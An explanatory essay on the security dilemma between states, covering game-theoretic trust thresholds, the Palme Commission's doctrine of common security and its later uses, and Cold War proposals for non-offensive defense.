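# Common security, reassurance and costly signals as ways out of the security dilemma

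## What is the security dilemma, and what would count as an escape?

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so states with no wish to attack end up competing. The dilemma arises because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Each state must protect itself, and its neighbors can count its ships and soldiers but cannot see what it intends to do with them. Since about 1950, historians and political scientists have used the idea to explain arms races and some wars, and they still disagree about whether states can escape it. Proposed ways out include common security, military forces built only for defense, unilateral restraint, and costly signals of peaceful intent.

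The idea of the security dilemma has two founders. The British historian Herbert Butterfield, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Historians writing long afterwards, he wrote, often find that both sides were partly in the right and that a shared predicament had brought them into conflict. The political scientist John Herz, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), named the dilemma and explained how it works. He argued that wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, each has to worry about attack. Each gathers power to protect itself from the others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues. Herz meant this to apply to groups and individuals generally, not only to modern states.

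Booth and Wheeler (2008) point out in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Herz and Butterfield emphasized different parts of the problem. For Herz, fear itself sets groups against one another. Butterfield traced the fear to a failure of imagination. He thought people who know their own intentions are peaceful cannot grasp that anyone else might find them threatening.

Later writers mostly start from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), which argues that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasted states, which have few harmless ways to protect themselves, with householders, who can bar their windows and avoid dark streets without alarming their neighbours.

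Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any coast, stop any country's trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that the two fleets were not comparable. A superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin." Jervis judges Grey half correct. The German navy was indeed an instrument against Britain, but the British, unlike the Germans, tended to overlook that German trade and colonies were at the mercy of the British fleet in any quarrel, whether or not anyone in London wanted this.

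### Fear or greed

It matters that Grey was half correct, because some states do arm in order to take things. Writers on the subject therefore distinguish security seekers, which prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner, from greedy states, which prefer to exploit the partner. The two can look the same from outside, since both have reasons to build ships.

Two accounts of how wars start correspond to the two types of adversary, the fearful and the greedy. Jervis compared them in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarize them. In the spiral model, the adversary is afraid. One side uses threats or punishment to improve the adversary's behavior, but the behavior gets worse because the threat confirms the fear. The threatening side concludes that it was too mild and tries again, and two countries with only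 minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, the adversary is greedy. One side makes a concession, expecting it to satisfy the adversary, who instead infers that pressure works and asks for more. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the adversary does not believe the warning and goes too far.

The same concession can be right or disastrous, depending on who receives it. Britain faced this choice in the mid-1930s over German rearmament. If Germany had been a security seeker with a grievance about the Treaty of Versailles, accepting its new military status would have removed the grievance and some of the fear, while resisting would have inflamed German nationalism. If Germany was greedy, acceptance gave away a lead in an arms race. British leaders leaned toward conciliation partly because of what they believed had caused the previous war. Jervis thinks the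 resulting policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe." He also thinks France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it kept a larger army than Britain did and moved quickly against any German assertiveness, at the risk of feeding a spiral.

Which model fits depends on the type of adversary and, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, on its strength, the legitimacy of its demands, and whether a concession would help it take more later. The notes also raise the awkward case of an aggressor that does not know it is one. Such a state forgets each act of aggression as soon as it is over, and because it does not think of itself as probing for weakness, appeasing it may be safer than confronting it.

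Poor thinking is one explanation for spirals, and examples are easy to find. At a Senate hearing in 1949 on the treaty that founded NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Jervis points out that if Americans assume Moscow knows their intentions are defensive, they will think it has no honest reason to object. They will then treat any objection as proof of aggressive plans, and so cannot recognize when the other side is frightened.

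But better thinking would not be enough. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation. Even a leader who fully understands the other side's possible fears does not know whether it is acting from fear or greed, and has to act anyway. Booth and Wheeler describe this as two decisions, first how to interpret the other side's arms and then how to respond. Misplaced suspicion creates hostility that neither side intended, and misplaced trust exposes a country to coercion.

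Scholars dispute how often two security seekers blunder into conflict. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from his models that such tragic spirals probably make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, reply that this need not hold when rivals interact repeatedly.

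### Two games and a threshold

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at some cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The author recommended building. Jervis, who reprints the passage, notices that it leaves out a fourth possibility, that neither country builds.

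In a simple game-theory model, two states each choose to cooperate (hold back, disarm, keep the agreement) or defect (arm, cheat, strike first) without knowing the other's choice, so there are four possible outcomes. How a state ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing. A security seeker is in a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a less valuable rabbit alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. A greedy state has the preferences of a player in a prisoners' dilemma, for whom the best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates.

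In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) paid laboratory subjects the dollar amounts below, rounded to the cent.

| This state | The other state | Payoff to a security seeker | Payoff to a greedy state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 1 | 2/3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Defects | Defects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0 |

The two types differ only in that the top two payoffs have changed places. That is enough to make the greedy state's decision trivial: whatever the other side does, defecting earns it 1/3 more than cooperating. The security seeker's decision depends on whom it is facing. Kydd calls the probability it assigns to the other being a security seeker its trust; write this as *t*. Suppose that other security seekers will cooperate, and that greedy states, as always, will defect. Then the expected payoffs are:

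- from cooperating: *t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × 0 = *t*
- from defecting: *t* × 2/3 + (1 − *t*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *t*/3

Cooperating is at least as good when *t* ≥ 1/3 + *t*/3, which simplifies to *t* ≥ 1/2. In a single round with these payoffs, a security seeker cooperates only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other side is also a security seeker.

Now suppose two security seekers have a trust of 0.4 in each other. Each expects a payoff of 0.4 from cooperating and about 0.47 from defecting, so both defect and get 1/3, when each could have had 1 if both had cooperated. Neither has miscalculated. This is the security dilemma in its simplest form, and good will on either side doesn't change the result as long as the other side can't see it.

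This argument depends partly on the supposition that other security seekers cooperate. If a state expects even security seekers to defect, it should defect too, however much it trusts them, since a payoff of 1/3 is better than 0. High trust makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Trust must also be mutual. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a case in which everyone knows one state is peaceful, but that state has serious doubts about the other. The first state defects out of fear, and the second expects this and defects too, so the first gains nothing from its peaceful reputation.

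The trust a security seeker needs also depends on the payoffs, so it need not be one half. Acemoglu and Wolitzky set mutual defection at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1, and call the gain from exploiting a cooperator *g* and the loss from cooperating with a defector *l*. In their general version, a security seeker needs trust of at least *l* / (1 − *g* + *l*). The payoffs in the table correspond to *g* = *l* = 1/2, which gives one half again. If *g* stays the same, doubling *l* raises the requirement to two thirds, multiplying *l* by nine raises it to 0.9, and halving *l* lowers it to one third.

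Offensive realists, the most pessimistic school in the field, hold that states can almost never be confident about one another's intentions and so must assume the worst. In the game, this means acting as if *t* were zero. With the payoffs in the table, that is bad advice for a state whose trust is 0.8, which would expect 0.8 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting. But if a single betrayal could end the state's independence, the required trust is close to certainty, and assuming the worst is nearly right. The dispute about human nature and anarchy is therefore partly about the size of *l*. Jervis similarly argues that states that can survive a surprise attack, or being cheated in a bargain, have time to wait and see what the other side does.

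### What an escape has to achieve

An escape from the security dilemma has to let security seekers cooperate with one another without leaving them vulnerable to greedy states. Achieving only one of these is easy. A state can avoid exploitation by never cooperating, but it will then be drawn into repeated arms races with countries that meant it no harm. If it always cooperates, it will get along well with other security seekers, but greedy states can exploit it.

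Overwhelming strength does not count as an escape, although many governments would pick it. Jervis argues that if a state becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than its neighbors, it could also exploit them, so they arm. He prefers a position in which a state would suffer little if others cheated but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down, because the others still have something it values.

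No escape can be strictly final, because leaders and their aims change, and a state that reads a rival's leaders correctly today learns little about their successors. Booth and Wheeler sort opinion on this into three camps: fatalists, who think security competition is permanent; mitigators, who think institutions and habits can reduce it for a time; and transcenders, who think a community of real trust among nations is possible in principle, however unlikely it looks at present. The standard set out above would be met if security seekers could recognize one another often enough, and early enough, to cooperate where it matters, even if the transcenders are wrong.

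The four proposals address different parts of the problem. Common security, the doctrine that adversaries in the nuclear age can be safe only together, concerns shared aims. Each government is to treat its rival's safety as a condition of its own. Non-offensive defense concerns capabilities. A force that can defeat an invasion but not carry one out leaves neighbors with less to lose by cooperating, provided that they can tell it from an ordinary force. Unilateral restraint, which means giving up or limiting a capability without waiting for a matching step, concerns who moves first. Costly signals concern beliefs. An act that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating gives others a reason to raise *t*, and a smaller exchange before the main one can provide an opportunity for such an act.

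A civilizational security project is an organized effort to protect humanity as a whole from catastrophe. The philosophers Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom have both written about efforts on this scale. Such a project needs the cooperation of states that may fear it because, like Britain's fleet, it can frighten others even when it is meant to provide safety. A worldwide watch for engineered pathogens, for example, would need inspectors inside laboratories, and what they learned there would interest any intelligence service. The power to halt dangerous research in a country is also a power over that country. Governments outside the project would have to guess at the intentions of the people running it, who would in turn have to guess which governments had joined in good faith and which had joined to learn what the others were doing.

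Such a project has one disadvantage compared with a navy, because it depends on rivals opening their laboratories to inspection and cannot succeed if they refuse to take part. Britain could keep its shipping lanes open even while Germany remained suspicious.

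## What did the Palme Commission mean by common security?

The doctrine of common security, which relies on restraint and negotiated limits, comes from the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, known as the Palme Commission after its chairman, the Swedish politician Olof Palme. The commission first met in Vienna in September 1980. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan nine months earlier, and President Carter had responded by asking the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Palme (1982) recalled in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*, a speech at the United Nations on 23 June 1982, that rescuing this treaty had seemed the most urgent problem at the first meeting.

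The commission had seventeen members. Seven came from NATO countries, including Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state until April 1980, and David Owen, a former British foreign secretary. Two came from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, and six from developing countries. The other two were Palme and a Japanese diplomat. All served in a personal capacity, but some were more independent of their governments than others. Most of the Western politicians, like Palme, were out of office, whereas the Soviet member, Georgi Arbatov, sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee and is unlikely to have signed anything Moscow strongly opposed.

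The Palme Commission's members adopted their report on 25 April 1982, according to *Policies for Common Security* (1985), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The English edition was called *Common Security: A Programme for Disarmament*. The UN also circulated a French translation titled *Sécurité collective* (1983), which means "collective security", a different idea.

The report sets out six principles. All nations have a right to security, and military force is not a legitimate way to settle disputes between them. Governments should show restraint. Military superiority cannot give them security, so they need to reduce their weapons and limit how advanced those weapons become. Finally, they should not tie arms negotiations to political events.

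### The proposals and the disagreements

The commission wanted governments to carry out some measures within two years and others within five. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to settle the remaining issues in SALT II and keep the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defenses against missiles. It also wanted them to agree on medium-range missile numbers low enough for NATO to cancel the new missiles it planned for Europe. Other proposals included a ban on all nuclear tests and a zone without chemical weapons in Europe.

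NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been negotiating over troops in Central Europe since 1973. They had largely accepted a ceiling of 900,000 men each but could not agree on how many were already there. The commission urged their foreign ministers to reach an agreement by the end of 1982, but the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

The commission proposed that the UN respond to border conflicts in the developing world by sending fact-finders, then observers, and then troops, if possible before any fighting began. The plan required the permanent members of the Security Council to promise not to veto such missions, as far as possible. Palme thought the chances of this were "rather good".

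The most controversial proposal was a zone free of battlefield nuclear weapons, perhaps 150 kilometers deep on each side of the East–West border. These weapons were short-range rockets, mines and artillery shells, placed so far forward that commanders might have to use them early in a war or lose them to the enemy. Arbatov doubted that the zone was worth negotiating, since either side could quickly bring the warheads back. Palme answered at the UN that if the zone had so little military value, agreeing to it carried equally little risk. Egon Bahr, the West German member, wanted to go further and remove nuclear weapons from every European country that did not own them. Vance, Owen and the Canadian member, Robert Ford, thought their colleagues were making too much of the neutron bomb, and the six principles could not settle any of these disagreements.

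### The argument and its premises

Palme argued at the UN that no state can defend itself effectively against a nuclear attack, so a state cannot make itself safe by having more weapons than its rival. Deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, may also fail. He concluded that adversaries have to seek security with one another, because "they can survive only together."

The first premise was true in 1982, and for a large attack it is still true. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research program to find a defense, but more than four decades later no country can stop hundreds of warheads arriving together. The commission nevertheless called the ABM Treaty indispensable, although a treaty against defenses seems unnecessary if defense is impossible. The usual explanation is that a defense that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy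 had left after a surprise strike on its bases. A country with such a defense might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would know this. So mutual vulnerability results partly from the limits of technology, but states also have to preserve it by agreement. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

The premise also applies only where both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. A country without such weapons is vulnerable to a nuclear-armed neighbor, but the neighbor isn't vulnerable to it.

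The second premise follows from the first for nuclear warheads. By American estimates, the Soviet Union would have about 8,000 strategic warheads and bombs in 1982 and the United States about 9,400. Another thousand on either side would have left both just as exposed. The premise is much weaker for conventional forces, since a country whose army can defeat its neighbor's is safer from that neighbor, at least until the neighbor catches up. Superiority can also help a country win territory or get its way in a dispute. Showing that it doesn't bring safety will not dissuade a government that wants it for such reasons.

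On the third premise, the commission listed several ways deterrence could fail: technical accidents, human error, misunderstandings and local wars that draw in the great powers. The first two had recent examples. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false alarms on two separate days.

The absence of a nuclear war between the superpowers is weaker evidence for deterrence than it sounds. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 44 years from 1982 to 2026 without one would be 0.99^44, or about 64%. Over a century, the same risk would make war more likely than not. But the commission also needed to show that its alternative would fail less often, which is harder. In a world without nuclear weapons, for instance, a state that secretly kept ten would have an enormous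 advantage.

The last step, from the failure of unilateral security to the need for cooperation, has a gap. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that both sides would be better off cooperating. The players in a stag hunt already know this but don't trust each other, and repeating the benefits of cooperation doesn't create that trust.

The doctrine can still change what governments prefer. Suppose a government ranks superiority first because it thinks superiority would make it safe. If the commission persuades it otherwise, it may come to rank mutual restraint first, which is the preference of a player in a stag hunt rather than a prisoners' dilemma. This is probably the best argument for common security, and it depends on people inside each government accepting the commission's reasoning. Arbatov, who later advised Gorbachev, seems to have accepted it. But American officials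 had no way to see that he had, so his change of mind was of limited use to them at the time.

### Parity without linkage

If neither side may seek superiority, each needs a standard for how much military strength is enough. The commission chose parity, meaning rough equality. Palme justified this choice to the UN on practical grounds, saying that because only the parties themselves can define parity, a government that accepts it has committed itself to negotiating.

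The force figures in the commission's report show why the parties would have to negotiate. The first three rows below are for June 1979 and the last is the American estimate for 1982.

| Strategic forces | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,398 | 1,054 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 950 | 656 |
| Heavy bombers | 156 | 574, about 220 of them in storage |
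| Warheads and bombs | 8,000 | 9,400 |

The Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and the United States in bombers and warheads, so each could truthfully say it was behind. The Palme Commission accepted that parity was partly subjective. It thought a fair balance should allow for geography, history and military tradition rather than require identical forces. SALT II worked roughly this way, giving each side the same total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers and some freedom over the mix.

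Two countries with equal forces may still both fear a surprise attack if whoever strikes first can destroy the other's weapons. The commission saw this problem and asked negotiators to start with the weapons each side found most threatening. The kind of weapon may matter more than the number, and people who wanted armies built only for defense started from this idea.

The commission also rejected linkage, the practice of making arms talks depend on how the adversary behaves elsewhere, as Carter did with SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It argued that both sides negotiate because they gain from it, not as a reward for good conduct, and that they most need to talk when relations are at their worst. It wanted diplomats to keep conflicts separate so that a quarrel over one would not stop progress on the others. But it conceded that arms talks would not get far unless political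 relations improved alongside them.

The case for linkage is reasonable. A government that invades a neighbor while negotiating reveals something about its aims, and a partner trying to judge whether it is greedy or a security seeker should not ignore that. The commission answered that a good arms treaty does not need much trust. If both sides benefit from the treaty and can check compliance well enough, cheating damages the cheater's own interests. The commission therefore asked for adequate verification, since demanding perfect verification would prevent any agreement. This seems right for treaties like SALT II, where satellites could count most of what mattered, but less so for agreements where a violation is easy to hide or could quickly give the cheater a decisive advantage.

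All three of the largest nuclear powers have since used linkage. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, citing Western help for Ukraine. Russia refused when the United States offered arms talks separate from the war. China halted arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. New START expired in February 2026.

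### Collective security, deterrence and arms control

Common security is about how two rivals treat each other before anyone has attacked, whereas under collective security, states promise to act together against any aggressor, including one of their own number. The UN Charter was meant to work like this, with the Security Council able to impose sanctions or send troops. Collective security relies on confronting the aggressor with a superior coalition, which would make little sense against a superpower with thousands of warheads. The commission favored both approaches, but expected collective security to be used mainly in conflicts between smaller states.

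Palme told the UN that common security must replace "the present expedient of deterrence through armaments", but the commission did not ask anyone to give up deterrence soon. It wanted the superpowers to reduce their arsenals in stages to small forces that could survive an attack, and to abolish those forces only at the end. During those stages, which might last for decades, each side could still retaliate. The commission did want governments to drop at once any plan to win a nuclear war or keep one limited.

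Ordinary arms control can serve almost any purpose. Two governments may limit a weapon to save money or to steer the competition toward weapons they are better at building, while remaining rivals in everything else. Under common security, arms control aims to make both sides safer and, in the long run, to end the competition. Disarmament advocates have not settled whether that long-run goal is necessary. Collins (2024), in *Common Security and Arms Control*, asks whether states could eliminate nuclear weapons while keeping their present competitive security arrangements.

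### What if the adversary wants gain?

The strongest objection to common security is that it assumes the adversary wants to be safe. A greedy state sees restraint as an opportunity. The commission acknowledged that states usually arm in self-defense but sometimes to gain an advantage, and that some had built armies for conquest or prestige. But its program has no separate advice for dealing with a superpower with such aims.

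It does have a reply, which is that mutual vulnerability binds greedy states too. A government that would happily take its neighbor's territory still does not want its own cities destroyed. The payoffs used earlier for the security dilemma show how far this goes. A greedy state gets 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner and 2/3 from cooperating with it. Suppose that exploitation now carries a probability *p* of nuclear war, and that war is worth −*D* to the greedy state. Its expected payoff from exploitation is (1 − *p*) − *pD*. Cooperation is at least as good when

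*p* ≥ 1 / (3(1 + *D*)).

If *D* is 99, meaning that nuclear war is 99 times as bad as successful exploitation is good, a risk of one in 300 is enough to make the greedy state cooperate out of fear, though it remains greedy.

But a greedy state can choose which gains to pursue. When the risk is one in 3,000, exploitation yields about 0.97 and the state goes ahead. It will therefore look for gains too small or too distant for the other side to risk nuclear war over. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that when both sides are sure neither will start a nuclear war, smaller wars may become easier to start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at a time of rough nuclear parity. In Ukraine since 2022, nuclear weapons have probably helped keep Russia and NATO from fighting each other directly, but they have not protected Ukraine, which has none.

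A greedy state can also exploit the other side's fear. If both sides dread nuclear war, the one more willing to raise the risk may get concessions from the other, and Russia made nuclear threats when it invaded Ukraine. The reply also depends on deterrence, which the commission hoped to leave behind, because the greedy state holds back only while its rival can retaliate.

So the reply supports a narrower doctrine than the one the commission proposed. Even a government with bad intentions has reason to accept measures that make accidental or unwanted nuclear war less likely, such as crisis hotlines or limits on weapons suited to a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 despite little mutual trust, and the commission judged a decade later that both had kept it. But mutual vulnerability does not give a greedy state the same reason to leave its weaker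 neighbors alone, or to accept a political settlement it could improve by force.

### Indivisible security and later uses of the term

The phrase spread quickly among officials and researchers. SIPRI held a conference on it in September 1983, and the resulting book brought together Bahr, the American strategist Thomas Schelling and Vadim Zagladin, a senior Soviet party official. The UN Secretary-General issued a study of the subject, *Concepts of security* (1986). The original report had a cooler reception in the United States. Barry Blechman, one of the commission's experts, recalls that arms control groups liked it but that the media and the political establishment mostly did not. His recollection appears in *Common Security 2022* (2022), a successor report by Sweden's Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau and the International Trade Union Confederation.

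"Indivisible security" sounds much like "common security" but is an older phrase. It goes back to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 governments from both sides of the Cold War recognized that security in Europe was indivisible. In a charter signed in Istanbul in 1999, the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe promised not to strengthen their own security at the expense of other states. In the same paragraph, they affirmed every member's right to choose its alliances.

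Russia has relied on the charter's promise of indivisible security, and Western governments on the right to choose alliances. In December 2021 Moscow published draft treaties under which NATO would take in no more members, and the following month its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, asked Western governments how they could reconcile NATO's growth with indivisible security. The promise and the right can conflict, because one country's choice of alliance can make another feel less safe. But the Palme Commission had asked rivals to limit their own forces together, at levels they had negotiated and could verify, whereas Russia wanted a say over the choices of third countries, above all Ukraine. Bahr, whose own plan was among the most ambitious in the 1982 report, had insisted that the alliances remain intact because stability depended on them.

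On 4 February 2022, Putin and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, signed a joint statement that no state should ensure its own security at the expense of others, which was very close to Palme's wording. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine twenty days later. A state loses nothing by signing such a statement, so other governments learn little about its intentions from the signature.

Russia invaded Ukraine while the Olof Palme International Center, the International Peace Bureau (IPB) and the International Trade Union Confederation were finishing their report. They called the invasion a catastrophic breakdown in common security and a flagrant violation of the UN Charter, and asked for an immediate ceasefire and peace settlement. Sundström (2022), the head of the Palme Center, dates the report's launch to 21 April, eight weeks after the invasion began. Its six new principles cover far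 more than the Palme Commission's, including freedom from want and the regulation of cyberspace. The broader version is easier to agree with, but it loses much of the original argument, which rested on a specific fact about two nuclear-armed rivals. Neither set of principles makes clear what Ukraine should have done differently. In a separate text, *Common Security* (2022), the IPB called for the dissolution of military pacts, especially NATO. That departs from Bahr's position and would have removed the protection Russia's other neighbors relied on.

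Xi announced China's Global Security Initiative on the same day, 21 April 2022. It calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security and endorses indivisible security and respect for every country's legitimate security concerns. Parts of it, such as the preference for dialogue and the objection to seeking safety at others' expense, are compatible with the 1982 report. But the initiative has no equivalent of the commission's numerical ceilings, inspections or deadlines, and China has declined to join the United States and Russia in negotiated limits on nuclear forces. Without such commitments, a neighbor has little evidence for judging whether Beijing means to restrain itself or mainly wants American alliances in Asia to weaken.

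Peace groups and trade unions still promote the older meaning. In *Common Security*, a guide on a campaign website, Mellor (2025) warns that governments are spending record sums on their armed forces while citizens become less safe. Military spending has reached record levels, but it is harder to say whether this is making people less safe, because European governments have raised their budgets largely in response to Russia's invasion. The new weapons may well feed a spiral if Russia is acting mainly from fear, but they may prevent another war if it is acting from greed.

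## Can forces be built to defend without threatening?

Whether new weapons frighten a neighbor depends partly on what they can do. A line of bunkers helps stop an invasion but cannot carry one out, whereas an armored division can do both. Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends heavily on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether outsiders can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

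In Jervis's definition, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. This depends partly on how much it costs to offset a rival's new arms. Suppose each state can offset a dollar of its rival's new arms with 50 cents of its own. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other answers with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, until the race dies out after the two have spent $200 million between them. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each reaction is bigger than the last, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or starts a war. The advantage also depends on how much a state gains by striking first. When that gain is large, a frightened government has a reason to attack before its rival does.

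Outsiders can tell offense from defense when the forces a state needs for protection look different from those it would need for an attack. Security seekers can then recognize one another by what they buy. A greedy state has to build its attacking forces in view of its neighbors, which gives them time to prepare, and governments can agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack. Combining the two variables gives four situations:

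| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defending forces look alike** | Most dangerous. Security seekers arm like aggressors, and crises easily become wars. | The dilemma is milder. New arms add more to their owner's safety than they take from its rival's. |
| **They look different** | Security seekers can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may succeed. | Safest. Aggression is difficult, and preparations for it are visible. |

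Jervis thought that defense had the advantage in most periods of history, but that offensive and defensive forces looked alike. His reason was that fortifications protect land well but usually come with armies that can also attack. Beliefs matter as much as technology. Before 1914, technology favored defense, but European leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and thought offense was strong. Jervis argued that Germany and France could both have made themselves secure by building strong defenses.

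The historical record gives less support to the idea that strong offense causes war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), by the political scientist James Fearon, compares two periods. From 1648 to 1789, European wars were frequent, costly and mostly slow contests of attrition, which suggests that defense was strong. From 1815 to 1914, they were rarer and less costly, and decisive battles tended to end them quickly. Fearon suggests that a strong offense can favor peace by making the outcome of war more variable, because a government that might lose everything has reason to be careful. The two periods differed in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive. In a formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), states still do best when defense has a large advantage, because deterring an attack then costs little. But their welfare falls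 and then partly recovers as offense gets stronger, so a small shift toward defense may not help them.

### From weapons to whole forces

Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to sort offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that there were clear cases of each, even if nobody could draw a fine line between them. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

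But even an apparently defensive weapon can help an aggressor. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not come to their aid.

Supporters of non-offensive defense therefore judged the whole force, which should be able to defeat an invasion but not carry one out. Bjørn Møller, a Danish researcher who says he invented the term, looked at strategy, supply and organization as well as weapons. Tanks cannot go far beyond their own border without bridging equipment, fuel trucks or air cover. He also thought a force could be non-offensive toward one neighbor but not another, since Vietnam could invade Cambodia but not China.

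The Danish peace researcher Anders Boserup supplied a more exact test, which became known as mutual defensive superiority. He discussed it in a chapter of Boserup and Neild (1990), *The Foundations of Defensive Defence*. Let D stand for a state's ability to defend itself and O for its ability to attack. Two states, A and B, are both safe from invasion when

D_A > O_B and D_B > O_A.

Suppose an armored brigade adds 3 to a state's offense and 2 to its defense, while a static brigade of anti-tank infantry in prepared positions costs the same but adds nothing to offense and 4 to defense.

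| Forces | O_A | D_A | O_B | D_B | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side has 10 armored brigades | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | No |
| Each side has 5 armored brigades | 15 | 10 | 15 | 10 | No |
| A has 4 armored and 6 static, B has 10 armored | 12 | 32 | 30 | 20 | Yes |

Equal forces fail the test, and they still fail it when both are halved. In the last row A has much less offensive strength than B, yet neither can successfully invade the other. *Going on the Defensive to Denuclearize Europe*, a 1987 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, applied this argument to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. It added that nobody can measure parity anyway, which is a serious criticism of the Palme Commission's standard. But D and O are harder to measure than tank numbers because they are predictions about battles. Boserup's condition is most useful when defense exceeds offense by so much that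 rough estimates are enough.

The example also shows when a state can safely convert its forces alone. If a static brigade adds only 3 to defense, A's total defense is 26, and B can still invade even though it is now safe from A. If both sides convert to 4 armored and 6 static brigades, each has an offense of 12 and a defense of at least 20, even if static brigades defend no better than armored ones. So joint conversion works under much weaker assumptions than unilateral conversion.

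Boserup, quoted in Unterseher's *Ukraine* (2024), thought defense was naturally stronger because an attacker can use only forces that move. A defender can use those as well as rivers, mountains, fortifications, a population hostile to the attacker and perhaps the help of other states that fear the attacker. Soldiers' rule of thumb is that breaking through a prepared defense takes three times the defender's strength. But this applies to a single engagement, and the attacker chooses where to fight it. Along a wide front, many of the defender's static troops may be far from the attack.

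### The German and Danish designs

Most of the designs came from West Germany, where the bulk of NATO's ground forces faced the main Warsaw Pact armies. *Alternative Defence*, a book chapter on the West German military, links the surge of proposals in the early 1980s to the controversy over new American nuclear missiles. The designers wanted a conventional defense good enough that NATO would not have to threaten to use nuclear weapons first.

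Horst Afheldt, a German researcher, published the pioneering plan for a non-threatening defense in 1976. He adapted Kant's rule that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act, and proposed that a country should arm only in a way that could serve as a general rule for all countries. Small infantry teams with anti-tank missiles would cover West Germany, and stationary rocket artillery in the rear would fire on any breakthrough. There would be no mobile formations and few concentrated targets. An army like this could hardly threaten anyone, but it could not drive out an enemy that had dug in. It also relied so heavily on anti-tank missiles that an effective counter to them would have greatly weakened the whole army.

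Lutz Unterseher and his colleagues in the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy tried to correct this by adding armored troops. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher 1988) described a "web" of 450 infantry battalions, made up of about 300,000 West Germans, with each unit responsible for its own area. Minefields and sensors would cover the border, and the web would grow denser farther inside the country. About 200,000 mobile troops would move through it like spiders, in 150 combat battalions with supporting artillery and supply units. West Germany would provide 70 of these battalions and its allies the rest.

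The spiders would depend on the web's depots and underground communications, so they could move quickly inside West Germany but would have little support outside it. The plan needed 800,000 West Germans in wartime, including reserves and rear-area troops. That was about 200,000 fewer than NATO's existing plans required. In return, NATO would give up counteroffensives into Warsaw Pact territory. The design is less obviously harmless than Afheldt's because a suspicious neighbor has to believe that the armored battalions need the web.

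Albrecht von Müller, of the Max Planck Society, wanted to stop the attacker closer to the border than a defense in depth would, so as to surrender less land. Mines, sensors and concentrated artillery fire would form a barrier near the border, with anti-tank infantry behind it and armored units farther back. But the plan needed expensive technology, and the armored units might still worry the other side.

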